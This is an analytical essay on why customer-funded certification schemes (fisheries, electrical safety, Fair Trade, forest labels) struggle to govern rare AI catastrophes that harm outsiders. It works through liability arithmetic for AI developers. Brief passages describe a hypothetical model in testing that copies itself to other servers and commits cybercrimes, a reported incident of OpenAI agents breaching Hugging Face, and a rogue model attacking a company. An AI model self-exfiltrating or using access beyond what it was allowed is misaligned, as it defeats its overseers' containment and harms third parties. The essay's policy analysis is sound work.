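# Why market-driven certification struggles to govern catastrophic risks to outsiders

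## What is market-driven certification, and who are the outsiders at risk?

Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, a service or an organisation's way of working meets set requirements. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), some certificates are compulsory because a law or a contract requires them. Market-driven certification is voluntary. Firms apply because customers, retailers or investors reward those that hold the certificate, and they can let it lapse if the reward falls below the cost.

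Market-driven certification now also has backers as a way to govern advanced artificial intelligence. Britain had more than 524 companies that check AI systems, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a law that creates a framework for independent assessment of AI safety risks, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But much of the worry about advanced AI concerns people who buy nothing from the companies that build it. Can certification funded by customers protect them?

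### Standards, audits and certificates

A standard is a document that sets out requirements for common and repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses a water pipe to distinguish two kinds. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, in which case a steel pipe fails however well it holds water. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. Under either kind, a certificate covers only what its standard covers. In their example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord can't give confidence that the whole pot is electrically safe, because nobody has checked the heating element.

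*Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's official vocabulary for the field, defines an audit as the process of gathering information about a firm or product and judging it against requirements set beforehand. The certifier reviews the evidence and, if it shows that the firm or product meets the requirements, issues a certificate. It then repeats some of the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it. The certificate conveys assurance but, according to ISO/IEC, gives no legal guarantee by itself. Accreditation bodies confirm that certifiers are competent and impartial, but accreditation is not compulsory.

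### The life of one certificate

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) owns a standard for sustainable fishing and the blue fish label that goes with it. MSC's *Fishery certification guide* lays out the steps. A fishery can start with a confidential trial assessment, whose result it need never publish. It then chooses an accredited certifier, preferably after collecting a few quotes, and pays that certifier directly; MSC receives nothing from the deal. Fisheries have reported costs of anywhere from $15,000 to $120,000. (Whether it matters that the applicant picks and pays its own examiner is a question that returns with force in the debate over AI.)

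The assessment takes 12 to 18 months. The certifier scores the fishery on 28 indicators, where 60 is the minimum acceptable performance and 80 is global best practice. To pass, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of 80 under each of the standard's three principles. A score between 60 and 79 comes with a condition that the fishery raise it to 80, typically within five years. The certificate lasts five years, with annual audits, and then the fishery must be reassessed.

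The Gulf of Maine lobster fishery, off the north-eastern United States, was certified in December 2016. MSC (2022) recounts most of what followed. The fishery was first suspended in August 2020 over federal protections for the right whale, a critically endangered animal that can become tangled in fishing gear. It regained its certificate in September 2021, after new rules came in, and applied for renewal that November. In July 2022 a federal court found that the new rules did not satisfy the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Endangered Species Act. MSC's standard requires fisheries to comply with all relevant laws, so the certifier, MRAG Americas, began an expedited audit and announced a second suspension, effective 15 December 2022. MRAG suspended the fishery because of the court ruling, although it had found no evidence that the Maine fishery was responsible for any entanglement. MSC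 took no part in the decision, which its rules leave to the certifier.

The commercial penalty came before the formal one. By late November the supermarket chain Whole Foods had said it would stop selling Gulf of Maine lobster at hundreds of its stores, citing two sustainability organisations' decisions to withdraw their endorsements, as Whittle (2022) reported in *Maine is bereft as Whole Foods strikes local lobster from the menu*. It kept selling its existing stock, according to NECN, a New England news outlet. Fishermen could still lawfully catch lobster and any shop could still sell it, but the fishermen had lost the label and at least one large customer.

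The fishery could have had the suspension lifted through a corrective plan, which it had to publish within 90 days. But the association of companies that held the certificate later left the programme, according to Defenders of Wildlife, one of three groups that had formally objected to the renewal. MSC's register now lists the certificate as withdrawn.

The whales neither catch lobster nor buy it, yet a retailer's purchasing policy worked in their favour. This is a small piece of evidence that market pressure can sometimes help a party outside the sale. But market pressure did not achieve this alone. The certifier acted only after a court had applied public law, and MSC said explicitly that no new information about whale interactions had prompted the audit.

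Scholars call arrangements like MSC's transnational private regulation. Private bodies write the rules, which no treaty backs, and the rules spread across borders through trade because a supplier in any country must meet them to keep its buyers.

### Two meanings of "third party"

Writers on this subject use "third party" for two quite different groups of people, sometimes on the same page.

In certification, "first party," "second party" and "third party" describe who does the checking. The first party is the product's provider, including any consultant who audits the provider on its behalf and under its control. The second party, such as a purchaser, has an interest in using the product. The third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), which surveys plans for outside bodies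 to test or audit AI systems, uses "third party" in this sense.

In liability insurance, the same labels describe who has a claim on whom. The insured firm is the first party, the insurer is the second, and the person with a claim against the firm is the third. Monash University's *Third-Party Insurance* and IRMI's *Third party* both use the terms this way. The ISO/IEC standards committee evidently expected confusion, since a note to its definitions warns readers not to mix up its labels with the parties to a contract.

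The warning has not had much effect. Gabriel Weil's essay on AI liability, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), uses "third-party verification" for the work of the examiners and "nonconsenting third parties" for the victims. From here on, an *independent assessor* is a body separate from the developer that tests, audits or certifies it. An *outsider* is someone harmed by a product they did not make, sell or buy.

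### Sorting accidents by victim and by size

Outsiders and customers both suffer small harms as well as enormous ones. A table in Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) classifies accidents by whether the victim is a customer of the firm that caused the accident (a "product accident") or an outsider (a "non-product accident"), and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large (more than $100 million), rare and sudden. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in AI insurance, but he states that it did not fund the research, and the table does not depend on his view of insurance. His AI examples for the four categories are as follows.

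| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces copyrighted material that belongs to somebody else |
| **Over $100 million, rare and sudden** | A firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns and delays | A model that is still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it and shuts it down |

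His examples from older industries follow the same pattern. A power tool without proper safety features injures its owner, and a waste plant regularly leaks small amounts of toxins onto its neighbours. In the bottom row, a manufacturing defect brings down an airliner, and on the outsiders' side, a reactor core melts or an oil rig spills oil. The bottom row shows catastrophic risks, meaning risks of rare, sudden events that cause very large losses.

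Losses in that row start at $100 million but can be far larger. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 160,000 times that threshold, and thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. A certificate or insurance policy that works for a $200 million loss may be useless against one of that size, so it matters how large a loss an argument is about.

The table deliberately leaves out small, rare accidents, which matter least. It also omits frequent disasters, because they would force a response by themselves. If AI systems caused them regularly and engineers could not quickly stop it, Trout expects that investment would slow and activity in the industry would probably collapse. He also excludes deliberate attacks, since nobody can buy insurance for harm they intend. This last exclusion fits AI poorly, because a user who uses a model to attack strangers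 acts deliberately, but the developer who failed to prevent it looks more like a careless firm than a criminal one.

A single accident can also belong in both columns. When the coding agent brings down the platform, the firm that bought the agent is a customer, but many of the people locked out never dealt with the agent's maker, so they are outsiders by the definition above.

The bottom right cell matters most for certification. In Trout's example there, the model is still in testing and has no customers yet, so there is no sale for a certificate to influence. Something broadly similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil interprets the episode as a case of weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures he expects to lead to the gravest accidents.

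### The argument, and three replies

Market-driven certification influences developers when people with money to spend want what a certificate certifies. Customers will pay for a product that does not hurt them, so developers have a reason to seek certificates of that, and certifiers have a reason to do the work properly. Outsiders do not buy the product, so they cannot apply this pressure. Harm to them is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a typical market failure, in which companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in reducing harm, and gives the example of intimate images that a user makes with an AI system without the victim's consent. Weil concludes that customer demand is too weak a signal to produce enough investment in safety at the AI frontier.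 Courts could in principle put the cost back on the developer by awarding damages, but a catastrophe can cost more than the developer owns. The developer is then judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full award and so is not fully deterred by it, which leaves the incentive to take care weakest for the largest losses. A few customers or retailers may care about strangers, but they would have to care enough, and know enough, to make a developer spend heavily on preventing an event that may never happen.

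Three replies are worth testing. The first is compulsory insurance, which Weil favours. If developers had to insure against harm to outsiders, insurers would have a financial reason to insist on precautions. The second is that governments, which buy AI systems and control access to their markets, could refuse any developer without a certificate that covers outsiders' safety. The third is that developers already have a selfish reason to protect outsiders, because a disaster at one company would damage all of them. Trout calls the feared event "an AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, but he counts the industry's shared reputation among its collective action problems, in which each firm's rational choice can leave all of them worse off.

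## Why does private certification work when buyers, retailers or investors reward it?

Certification solves an information problem. A shopper choosing between two bags of coffee can compare the prices in the shop and the taste at home, but can't tell what the farmer earned. Economists call this a credence attribute, because the buyer can't check it before or after the purchase. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) explains why sellers struggle to fix this by themselves. Suppose one plantation pays its pickers properly, and so has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. It can print a claim about wages on its bags, but the rival can print the same claim without raising wages, so shoppers learn nothing from either and buy the cheaper bag. In the simplest models, the plantation that pays properly goes out of business, even if many shoppers would have paid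 more for its coffee.

When an independent inspector can refuse a certification mark, careless plantations can't simply claim it, so shoppers can use the mark to identify a quality they couldn't otherwise see. If enough shoppers choose the marked bag or pay more for it, producers have a reason to qualify.

The reward for certification has to exceed the cost of earning it. Under the Fair Trade rules of the time, a certified coffee farmer received at least $1.35 a pound for unwashed arabica beans, or the market price if that was higher, plus a premium of 20 cents. A cooperative selling 100,000 pounds would collect $20,000 in premiums. Applying makes sense if the audits and the changes to its farming cost less than those premiums plus the value of any protection from low prices.

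Private certification can fail if buyers don't trust the certifier, because they then learn nothing from the mark. It can also fail because even buyers who trust the certifier completely may not care enough about what it certifies to pay for it.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Electrical goods are the easy case because the buyer cares a great deal about safety. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Weil recounts that fire insurers backed it because electricity was new and dangerous and they had to pay when buildings burned, so they wanted honest tests. The laboratory answered to them for decades, and they bore the cost if it passed a bad product.

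Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests themselves, an apparent conflict of interest like the one that helped produce lenient credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil thinks the arrangement still works for UL because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt. Shoppers don't want a heater that sets fire to the bedroom, so manufacturers want a mark that shoppers trust. If a laboratory passed dangerous heaters, its mark would soon be worthless.

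The payer changed, but in both periods someone with money stood to lose from a bad test, first the insurer and then the customer. Weil tells the story to support compulsory insurance, and he infers his explanation of the second period. He has no measurement that separates the effect of customer demand from that of the reputation UL had built while insurers were paying. Still, it is hard to see how that reputation would have lasted if buyers had not cared about fires.

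### How one retailer can move many suppliers

UL's mark protects the person who buys the product, while labels on timber, fish and coffee are mostly meant to protect other people or places, often ones that governments had tried and failed to protect. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the best-known forest certifier, was founded in 1993, after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to produce a global agreement to stop deforestation. According to *‘Glocalizing’ land-use and forest governance in the tropics*, the FSC offered voluntary certification as an alternative to boycotting forest products.

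The political scientist Benjamin Cashore named schemes like this "non-state market-driven governance". *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (Cashore, 2002) describes how their organisers bypass the state's authority and use the market's supply chain to create incentives and force companies to comply. Unlike a conventional regulator, which gets its power from a legislature, an FSC-type scheme has power only as long as companies along the chain decide to go along with it. The Pacific Institute (2013) stresses that each company makes that decision for itself. Participation is voluntary, but a sawmill may have little choice if it would otherwise lose its largest customer.

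Certification spreads through supply chains. According to Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, certification systems encourage compliance by tracking responsibly produced goods from one firm to the next. A retailer that insists on certified timber needs certified wholesalers, who need certified sawmills, who need certified forests. One purchasing policy therefore reaches producers in every country that supplies the retailer, even if shoppers never notice the label.

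Certification can become almost a requirement for entering a market. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists calls forest and palm oil certificates "virtual must-haves" for companies that trade in such commodities, although no law requires them. Companies also use them to reassure shareholders, so investors add to the pressure. Big chains such as Walmart and Tesco sell Fair Trade goods, and the Fair Trade programme included over 1.3 million farmers in seventy countries in 2012.

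In Chile, a retailer helped secure an agreement to stop clearing natural forest years before parliament passed a law to protect it. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation there was the replacement of natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Parliament took 15 years to pass a native forest law, longer than for any other law in the country's history, and did so only in 2007. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes how the group ForestEthics instead urged Americans to demand an end to the clearing, including through an advertisement in the *New York Times* in September 2002. Home Depot, an American chain of hardware stores, then helped bring ten environmental groups together with Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies agreed to stop clearing natural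 forest on their land. A third company, MASISA, signed a similar agreement in 2007, by which time the participants owned 64% of the country's plantations.

In *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, Vogel (2006) reviewed case studies of private schemes on labour and the environment and found notable achievements, mixed results and striking failures. Firms that break the schemes' rules face market or social penalties but no legal ones. Vogel saw little sign that responsible conduct makes firms more profitable. He thought private schemes could complement effective government institutions but not replace them.

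### Four conditions, applied to timber

Mayer and Gereffi (2010), in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, hypothesise that the success of private governance, including certification, depends on four conditions: the structure of the supply chain; how much demand for a firm's products relies on its brand; whether consumers, workers or activists can organise to put pressure on producers; and how well the leading firms' commercial interests align with the social or environmental goal. They infer that private governance "will flourish in only a limited set of circumstances". Forestry fits some of these conditions much better than others.

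Certification works better when the supply chain is long and international and passes through a few companies at some point. A handful of large companies sold Chilean timber to American retailers, so a demand made in the United States reached most of Chile's plantations. By contrast, much fuelwood, including what families gather for their own cooking, never passes through a retailer with a purchasing policy, and production is highest in countries such as India and Brazil. The FSC has made some headway with charcoal, and Namibia now has 1.6 million hectares of certified land, partly because Europeans want certified charcoal.

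Brands matter in timber mostly in retail. Few people could name the company that grew the wood in their floorboards, but they know the shop that sold them. That is presumably why ForestEthics addressed American consumers rather than relying on Chilean ones.

There were many campaigners, and they could agree on what they wanted. Ten organisations joined the negotiations in Chile with one simple demand, that companies stop replacing natural forest with plantations. A company could agree to this, and outsiders could later check whether it had done so.

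Private certification is vulnerable to the interests of the leading firms. Companies profit from clearing forest, and a certificate offers them only access to customers in return for limiting it, so they have a reason to look for an easier certificate. In Chile, the forestry trade association worked with several quasi-governmental agencies to create one, called CERTFOR, without participation from environmental groups. Arauco and CMPC chose it for most of their subsidiaries, while other firms chose the FSC, which also restricted the certification of plantations that had already replaced natural forest. Because the two schemes made similar promises about future clearing, comparing them offers a rare chance to see whether the choice made a difference.

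### Do shoppers pay for strangers?

Fair-trade and forest labels count against the claim that customers will pay only for their own safety. A coffee farmer helps to make the product and so isn't strictly an outsider, but a shopper in Boston gains nothing material from the farmer's higher income. In one survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, over 75% of American coffee buyers in 2006 said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee. Because people like to look generous in surveys, the three researchers tested what shoppers did with their own money.

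The researchers worked with 26 stores of a large US grocery chain in four New England states in 2008 and 2009. They studied the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees that the stores sold loose from bins, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. In the first experiment, some stores put a two-inch Fair Trade label on the bins, while others used a dummy label of the same size that only named the brand. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels for another four. The researchers had paired similar stores and randomly picked which of each pair would start with the real label, so wealth or location could not easily explain a difference in sales. The dummy label controlled for the possibility that shoppers respond to any sticker.

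Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher under the real label. In the stores that began with the dummy label, sales barely changed from their earlier level, which suggests that the real label attracted buyers rather than that the dummy put them off. Some of the extra sales replaced purchases of other coffees. Sales of an unlabelled darker French roast fell by about 9%.

Shoppers in that experiment did not have to pay extra to support Fair Trade. In the second one, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and posted a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. The results were mixed.

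| | French roast | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per pound** | $11.99 to $12.99 (up 8%) | $10.99 to $11.99 (up 9%) |
| **Change in sales** | No fall (estimated 2% rise) | Fell by more than 30% |

Buyers of the cheaper blend reacted to the higher price as they would have for any coffee, and some appear to have switched to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99. Judging by the chain's past discounts, a 1% price increase on one of these coffees normally reduces its sales by about 4%, so an 8% increase should have cut French roast sales by roughly a third. The estimated change in French roast sales is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall of about 12%, but even that would be far smaller than usual. The French roast also outsold the blend by about two to one, so the buyers willing to pay more were not a small group.

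I would therefore take it as established that some shoppers pay for strangers. (There is older evidence in the same direction: canned tuna gained market share after the "dolphin-safe" label appeared in April 1990, and dolphins buy no tuna.)

Americans spent about $1.4 billion on Fair Trade goods in 2011, less than $5 each, and Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the retail coffee market. Some of the gap between that 3% and the 75% in the survey must reflect what shops stocked, but hardly all of it. The stores in the experiment were also in neighbourhoods where about a quarter of adults held graduate degrees, according to census figures. The programme distributed around $103 million in premiums in 2012, roughly $80 per farmer, on top of whatever farmers gained from the guaranteed minimum price. Hainmueller and colleagues considered the existing research on whether farmers benefit crude.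 Their own experiment measured demand for the label, which is necessary to protect farmers but not sufficient.

### What the labels did for forests

Forests are the better test of the second half, because satellites can monitor them. Heilmayr and Lambin used 25 years of land-use records from Chile, together with property boundaries and ownership, to compare CERTFOR, the FSC and the agreement that Home Depot had helped to arrange. They matched each participating property with similar ones outside the schemes, and compared how much the rate of clearing changed in each group between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. Matching was needed because owners who seek a certificate may be those who had stopped clearing anyway, and FSC properties did have lower past rates of deforestation than those in the other schemes. If certified land improved more than its matches, the scheme probably caused the difference.

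Together, the three schemes cut the annual rate at which owners replaced natural forest by 2–23%. FSC certification alone reduced the rate by about 0.87 percentage points, and the Home Depot agreement alone by about 0.51. The average rate across all the properties was a little over 2% a year. CERTFOR, the industry's own certificate, was the least effective and had no significant effect on its own. Heilmayr and Lambin also looked for signs that clearing had moved to neighbouring land, and found none.

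The combined estimate is less certain than the FSC result. It lost statistical significance under one alternative method of calculating the margin of error, though there was strong support for it in a model that accounted for differences between companies. The amount saved was also modest. All three schemes had promised to end conversion altogether, but they saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners in the sample converted 124,000 hectares over the whole 25 years, much of it before any scheme existed.

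In Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, villages lie inside logging concessions whose owners sell plywood, decking and container flooring. The villagers are outsiders to this trade, but they breathe the smoke. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compares trends in 67 villages in FSC-certified concessions with trends in similar villages in uncertified ones, before and after certification, which mostly took place around 2006. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points, although that estimate barely passes a lenient significance test. It also reduced the incidence of air pollution by 31% and of respiratory infections by 32%. However, gaps inside the forest grew by about 4 square kilometres on average, probably because of selective logging. The study covers only four concessions and about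 two years after certification, and its pollution and infection figures come from village leaders' answers to a government census.

Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, found lower forest loss where managers in the Brazilian Amazon had invited FSC auditors in, but the result was weaker in some regions. According to *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation*, studies of Cameroon, Mexico, Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia have mostly estimated less clearing in certified concessions, but few of those estimates were statistically significant.

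Certification looks less effective in global studies. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, tracked global tree cover loss from 2013 to 2023 and found no evidence that countries with more certified forest lost less tree cover. Perry (2024), in *Market-based schemes not reducing deforestation, poverty*, reported for the news agency AFP that a large scientific review that year had concluded that market-based approaches, including certification and carbon offsets, had largely failed to protect trees or reduce poverty.

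I don't think this overturns the Chilean and Indonesian results. Taylor and colleagues had to use national totals because certifiers don't publish the boundaries of all the forests they certify, and government-protected areas showed no benefit in the same analysis either. They accept that certification may have prevented larger losses. But their figures suggest why local gains might not produce a larger effect. Only about 10% of the world's forests were certified by 2019. Before the FSC suspended its Russian certificates after the invasion of Ukraine, nearly half of its certified area was in Russia and Canada. About 40% of the area certified under its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, was in Canada. Loss from causes other than fire was greatest in South America, followed by south-eastern Asia. Certification depends on buyers who want it, and those buyers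 are not spread evenly across the places where people cut down trees.

So the critics of market-driven certification can't claim that it never helps strangers. It does, at least sometimes and on some of the land.

### What a rare AI catastrophe lacks

One advantage of the forest and coffee schemes was that the harm they addressed was visible and ongoing. Owners in the Chilean sample converted 38% of their natural forest between 1986 and 2011, and anyone with satellite images could see it. A campaigner could point to a particular hillside, and an auditor could return a year later to check whether the trees were still there.

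Certifiers have much less to show customers when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose, hypothetically, that one AI developer has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster each year, while a more careful rival has a 1-in-1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has about a 90% chance of a spotless record, and the careful one has about a 99% chance. A customer comparing their records would very likely see no difference, even though one developer was ten times as dangerous. An auditor could still inspect precautions, such as how well a developer contains a model during testing. But customers would then have to care about a precaution whose benefit they have never seen, which is harder to convey on a label than a farmer's wages.

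Near misses fill part of this gap. The Hugging Face breach was public and gave campaigners a real failure to point to. If such failures keep occurring and coming to light, AI will look a little more like forestry. But that depends on developers detecting and disclosing their near misses, whereas campaigners could photograph a clearing without the logging company's cooperation.

AI already has many critics, and the leading developers sell to the public under well-known names, so campaigners can shame them. Mayer and Gereffi's brand condition probably fits consumer chatbots better than it fitted timber.

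Buyer pressure depends on a link between the purchase and the harm, and that link may be missing in an AI catastrophe. Timber companies cleared Chilean forest to sell the timber, so a retailer that refused it removed part of the reason for the clearing. In Weil's example of an AI catastrophe, a rogue model attacks a company without directly harming its own developer or user. A model still in testing, like the one in Trout's example, has no customers who could stop buying it. Customers could drop the developer's other products, but before the accident they would need information about the company's internal test as good as Whole Foods had about the lobster fishery.

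## Why does the incentive weaken when outsiders bear the loss?

Weil argued in July 2026 that much of the risk from the most advanced AI falls on people who don't use the system and never agreed to the danger, so customer demand is "too weak a signal to motivate adequate investments in safety".

Weil's "weak" incentive is one where customers pay for some safety, but too little. This leaves open how large the shortfall is and whether anything else makes it up.

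People who disagree with Weil about the remedy share much of his diagnosis. Seven years earlier, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) predicted that AI companies would spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. One of their examples was software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, where a biased prediction hurts the defendant rather than the buyer. Gillian Hadfield also developed the idea of licensed private regulators that developers pay, the kind of arrangement that Weil criticises.

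According to the market-failure account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, a condition missing from Weil's sentence. An outsider may therefore have nothing to withhold from the developer before the harm and be unable to identify who caused it afterwards.

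### What a safeguard is worth, and to whom

Suppose a safeguard, such as tighter containment of models during testing, lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by *d*. In the catastrophe, the developer's own customers would lose *B* and outsiders would lose *H*. A court could take assets worth *A* from the developer.

Customers who understood the risk perfectly would pay up to d × B a year, because that is the loss the safeguard spares them on average. Fear of lawsuits adds d × min(H, A), where min(H, A) means whichever of H and A is smaller. Compensation stops at what the outsiders lost, and it also stops when the developer has nothing left. The developer therefore has a reason to buy the safeguard only if it costs less than

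d × B + d × min(H, A)

a year. Society gains more than that whenever H is larger than A, because the safeguard is worth having at any cost below

d × (B + H).

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.001. The catastrophe would cost customers $1 billion and outsiders $1,000 billion. The developer has $20 billion that a court could reach.

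| | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| What customers will pay | 0.001 × $1 billion | $1 million |
| What liability adds | 0.001 × $20 billion | $20 million |
| Developer's total incentive | | $21 million |
| Society's gain | 0.001 × $1,001 billion | $1,001 million |

A developer that spends $50 million to gain $21 million is $29 million worse off each year, so it doesn't buy the safeguard, even though the safeguard would save society about $20 for every dollar spent.

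Better certification would not change the result. Suppose an incorruptible certifier proved to every customer that the safeguard works as described. Customers who had offered less because of doubt might then offer the full $1 million, but they would have no reason of their own to offer more, because learning about a risk to outsiders doesn't make customers bear the loss.

The shortfall depends heavily on the size of the disaster. The reference points in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) are Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, put at $16 trillion, a figure Weil also cites. The next table changes only the loss to outsiders.

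| Outsiders' loss | Developer's incentive | Society's gain | Incentive as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $11 million | $11 million | 100% |
| $125 billion (Katrina) | $21 million | $126 million | 17% |
| $1,000 billion | $21 million | $1,001 million | 2% |
| $16,000 billion (COVID-19) | $21 million | $16,001 million | 0.1% |

A $10 billion accident leaves no shortfall. The developer can pay the whole bill, so it has a full incentive to spend up to what the safeguard is worth, even though its customers care about only a small part of the harm. In this case the safeguard is worth $11 million and costs $50 million, so nobody should buy it. Above $20 billion, each further dollar of damage falls on the victims and adds nothing to the developer's incentive. The argument against relying on customers is therefore strongest for catastrophes, and much weaker for ordinary harm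 to outsiders in a country with working courts.

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption as a worst case, but say they don't believe it, because many of the people who run companies care about whom they hurt. The worst case is useful for judging certification because a scheme that works only with conscientious developers adds little where it is most needed.

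### What share prices show

The customers' term in the formula leaves out any business a company loses because it hurt strangers. That may be too cynical, since buyers and investors may in fact leave such companies. Financial regulation in Britain offers a fairly clean test of whether they do.

Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange kept their investigations secret until they had established misconduct and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the offence and the fine on the same day. In the United States, such news tends to come out in pieces over several years, which makes the market's reaction hard to measure. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, collected the British announcements, starting from 341 enforcement cases, and measured the movements in penalised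 companies' share prices that the wider market did not explain. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the fall in the company's value, and counted the rest as damage to its reputation.

On average, shareholders lost about nine times the fine. But the reputational loss appeared only when the company had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products. When the victims didn't trade with the company, as with money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues had predicted this. Customers who learn that a company cheats its customers will deal with it on worse terms or not at all, but they have no such reason to change if it harmed somebody else. In a VoxEU summary for general readers, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the researchers conclude that regulators should impose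 much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders.

Studies of pollution have found something similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental rules lost market value, but the losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss was reputational. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the old data and on newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

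These results fit the formula well, since the law penalized the company for outsiders' losses and its customers hardly did. But the studies covered ordinary wrongdoing, and a disaster that killed thousands would get far more attention than a fine for weak controls. Buyers also sometimes act on harm to outsiders, as when Whole Foods stopped selling Maine lobster to protect whales. The studies don't show how buyers would treat a developer after a catastrophe, but they give reason to doubt that buyers would reward it for protecting outsiders beforehand.

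### What courts can add

Customers supply $1 million towards a $50 million safeguard, so the incentive to adopt it depends almost entirely on liability. As the formula shows, liability deters less if the developer is judgment-proof. Weil writes that judgments above a developer's liquidation value (roughly, what its assets would fetch if it closed) "deter nothing". Friedman points out that the victims also go without full compensation.

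Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and would survive easily. Start-ups would find it much harder. Mistral, a French developer, had annualised revenue of about $30 million, and a start-up's main assets are typically algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of its staff. A court can't seize engineers' knowledge to pay damages, and in California, where many of them work, employers can't stop them from joining a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, since they might have been able to raise the money if the liability had not scared off their investors.

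Like Weil, Trout had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and he was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Revenue growth since then has probably strengthened his case. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Trout had put Anthropic at about $2 billion and reported that OpenAI expected $13 billion for 2025. Revenue isn't the same as assets that a court can seize, but a $20 billion judgment would no longer obviously destroy these companies.

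Suppose the developer in the example has $300 billion that a court could reach. Avoiding liability is then worth $300 million a year to it, so it buys the $50 million safeguard. That much supports the defenders of liability. But the same developer would still refuse a safeguard that cost $400 million, although society would gain $1,001 million from it, and its $300 billion would cover less than 2% of a $16 trillion loss. Trout and Weil disagree less than they seem to. Trout asked whether large developers could pay for the biggest loss that insurers would cover, and mostly they could. Weil is worried about losses many times larger, which no company could pay.

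(One effect pushes the other way. Money that a company spends on care is money that its creditors and victims can't take from it after an accident, so for a company at risk of bankruptcy, care comes at a discount. Trout relays this point from the economist Randolph Beard, together with a reply from the legal scholar Steven Shavell that the discount shrinks as accidents get rarer. If the chance of ruin is 1% a year, a dollar of precaution costs the owners about 99 cents.)

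The developer's expected liability also depends on the chance that a court makes it pay. Once that chance is included, the developer with $300 billion again refuses the $50 million safeguard if it thinks victims have less than about a one-in-six chance of winning. That estimate is plausible for some kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, partly because developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also split among the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. Trout doubts that present law would hold developers liable for many harms that arise when numerous AI agents interact. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is an easier case, because the agents belonged to one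 known company. Bengio and colleagues describe the question of liability as unsettled, and report that some experts expect liability to be an important protection.

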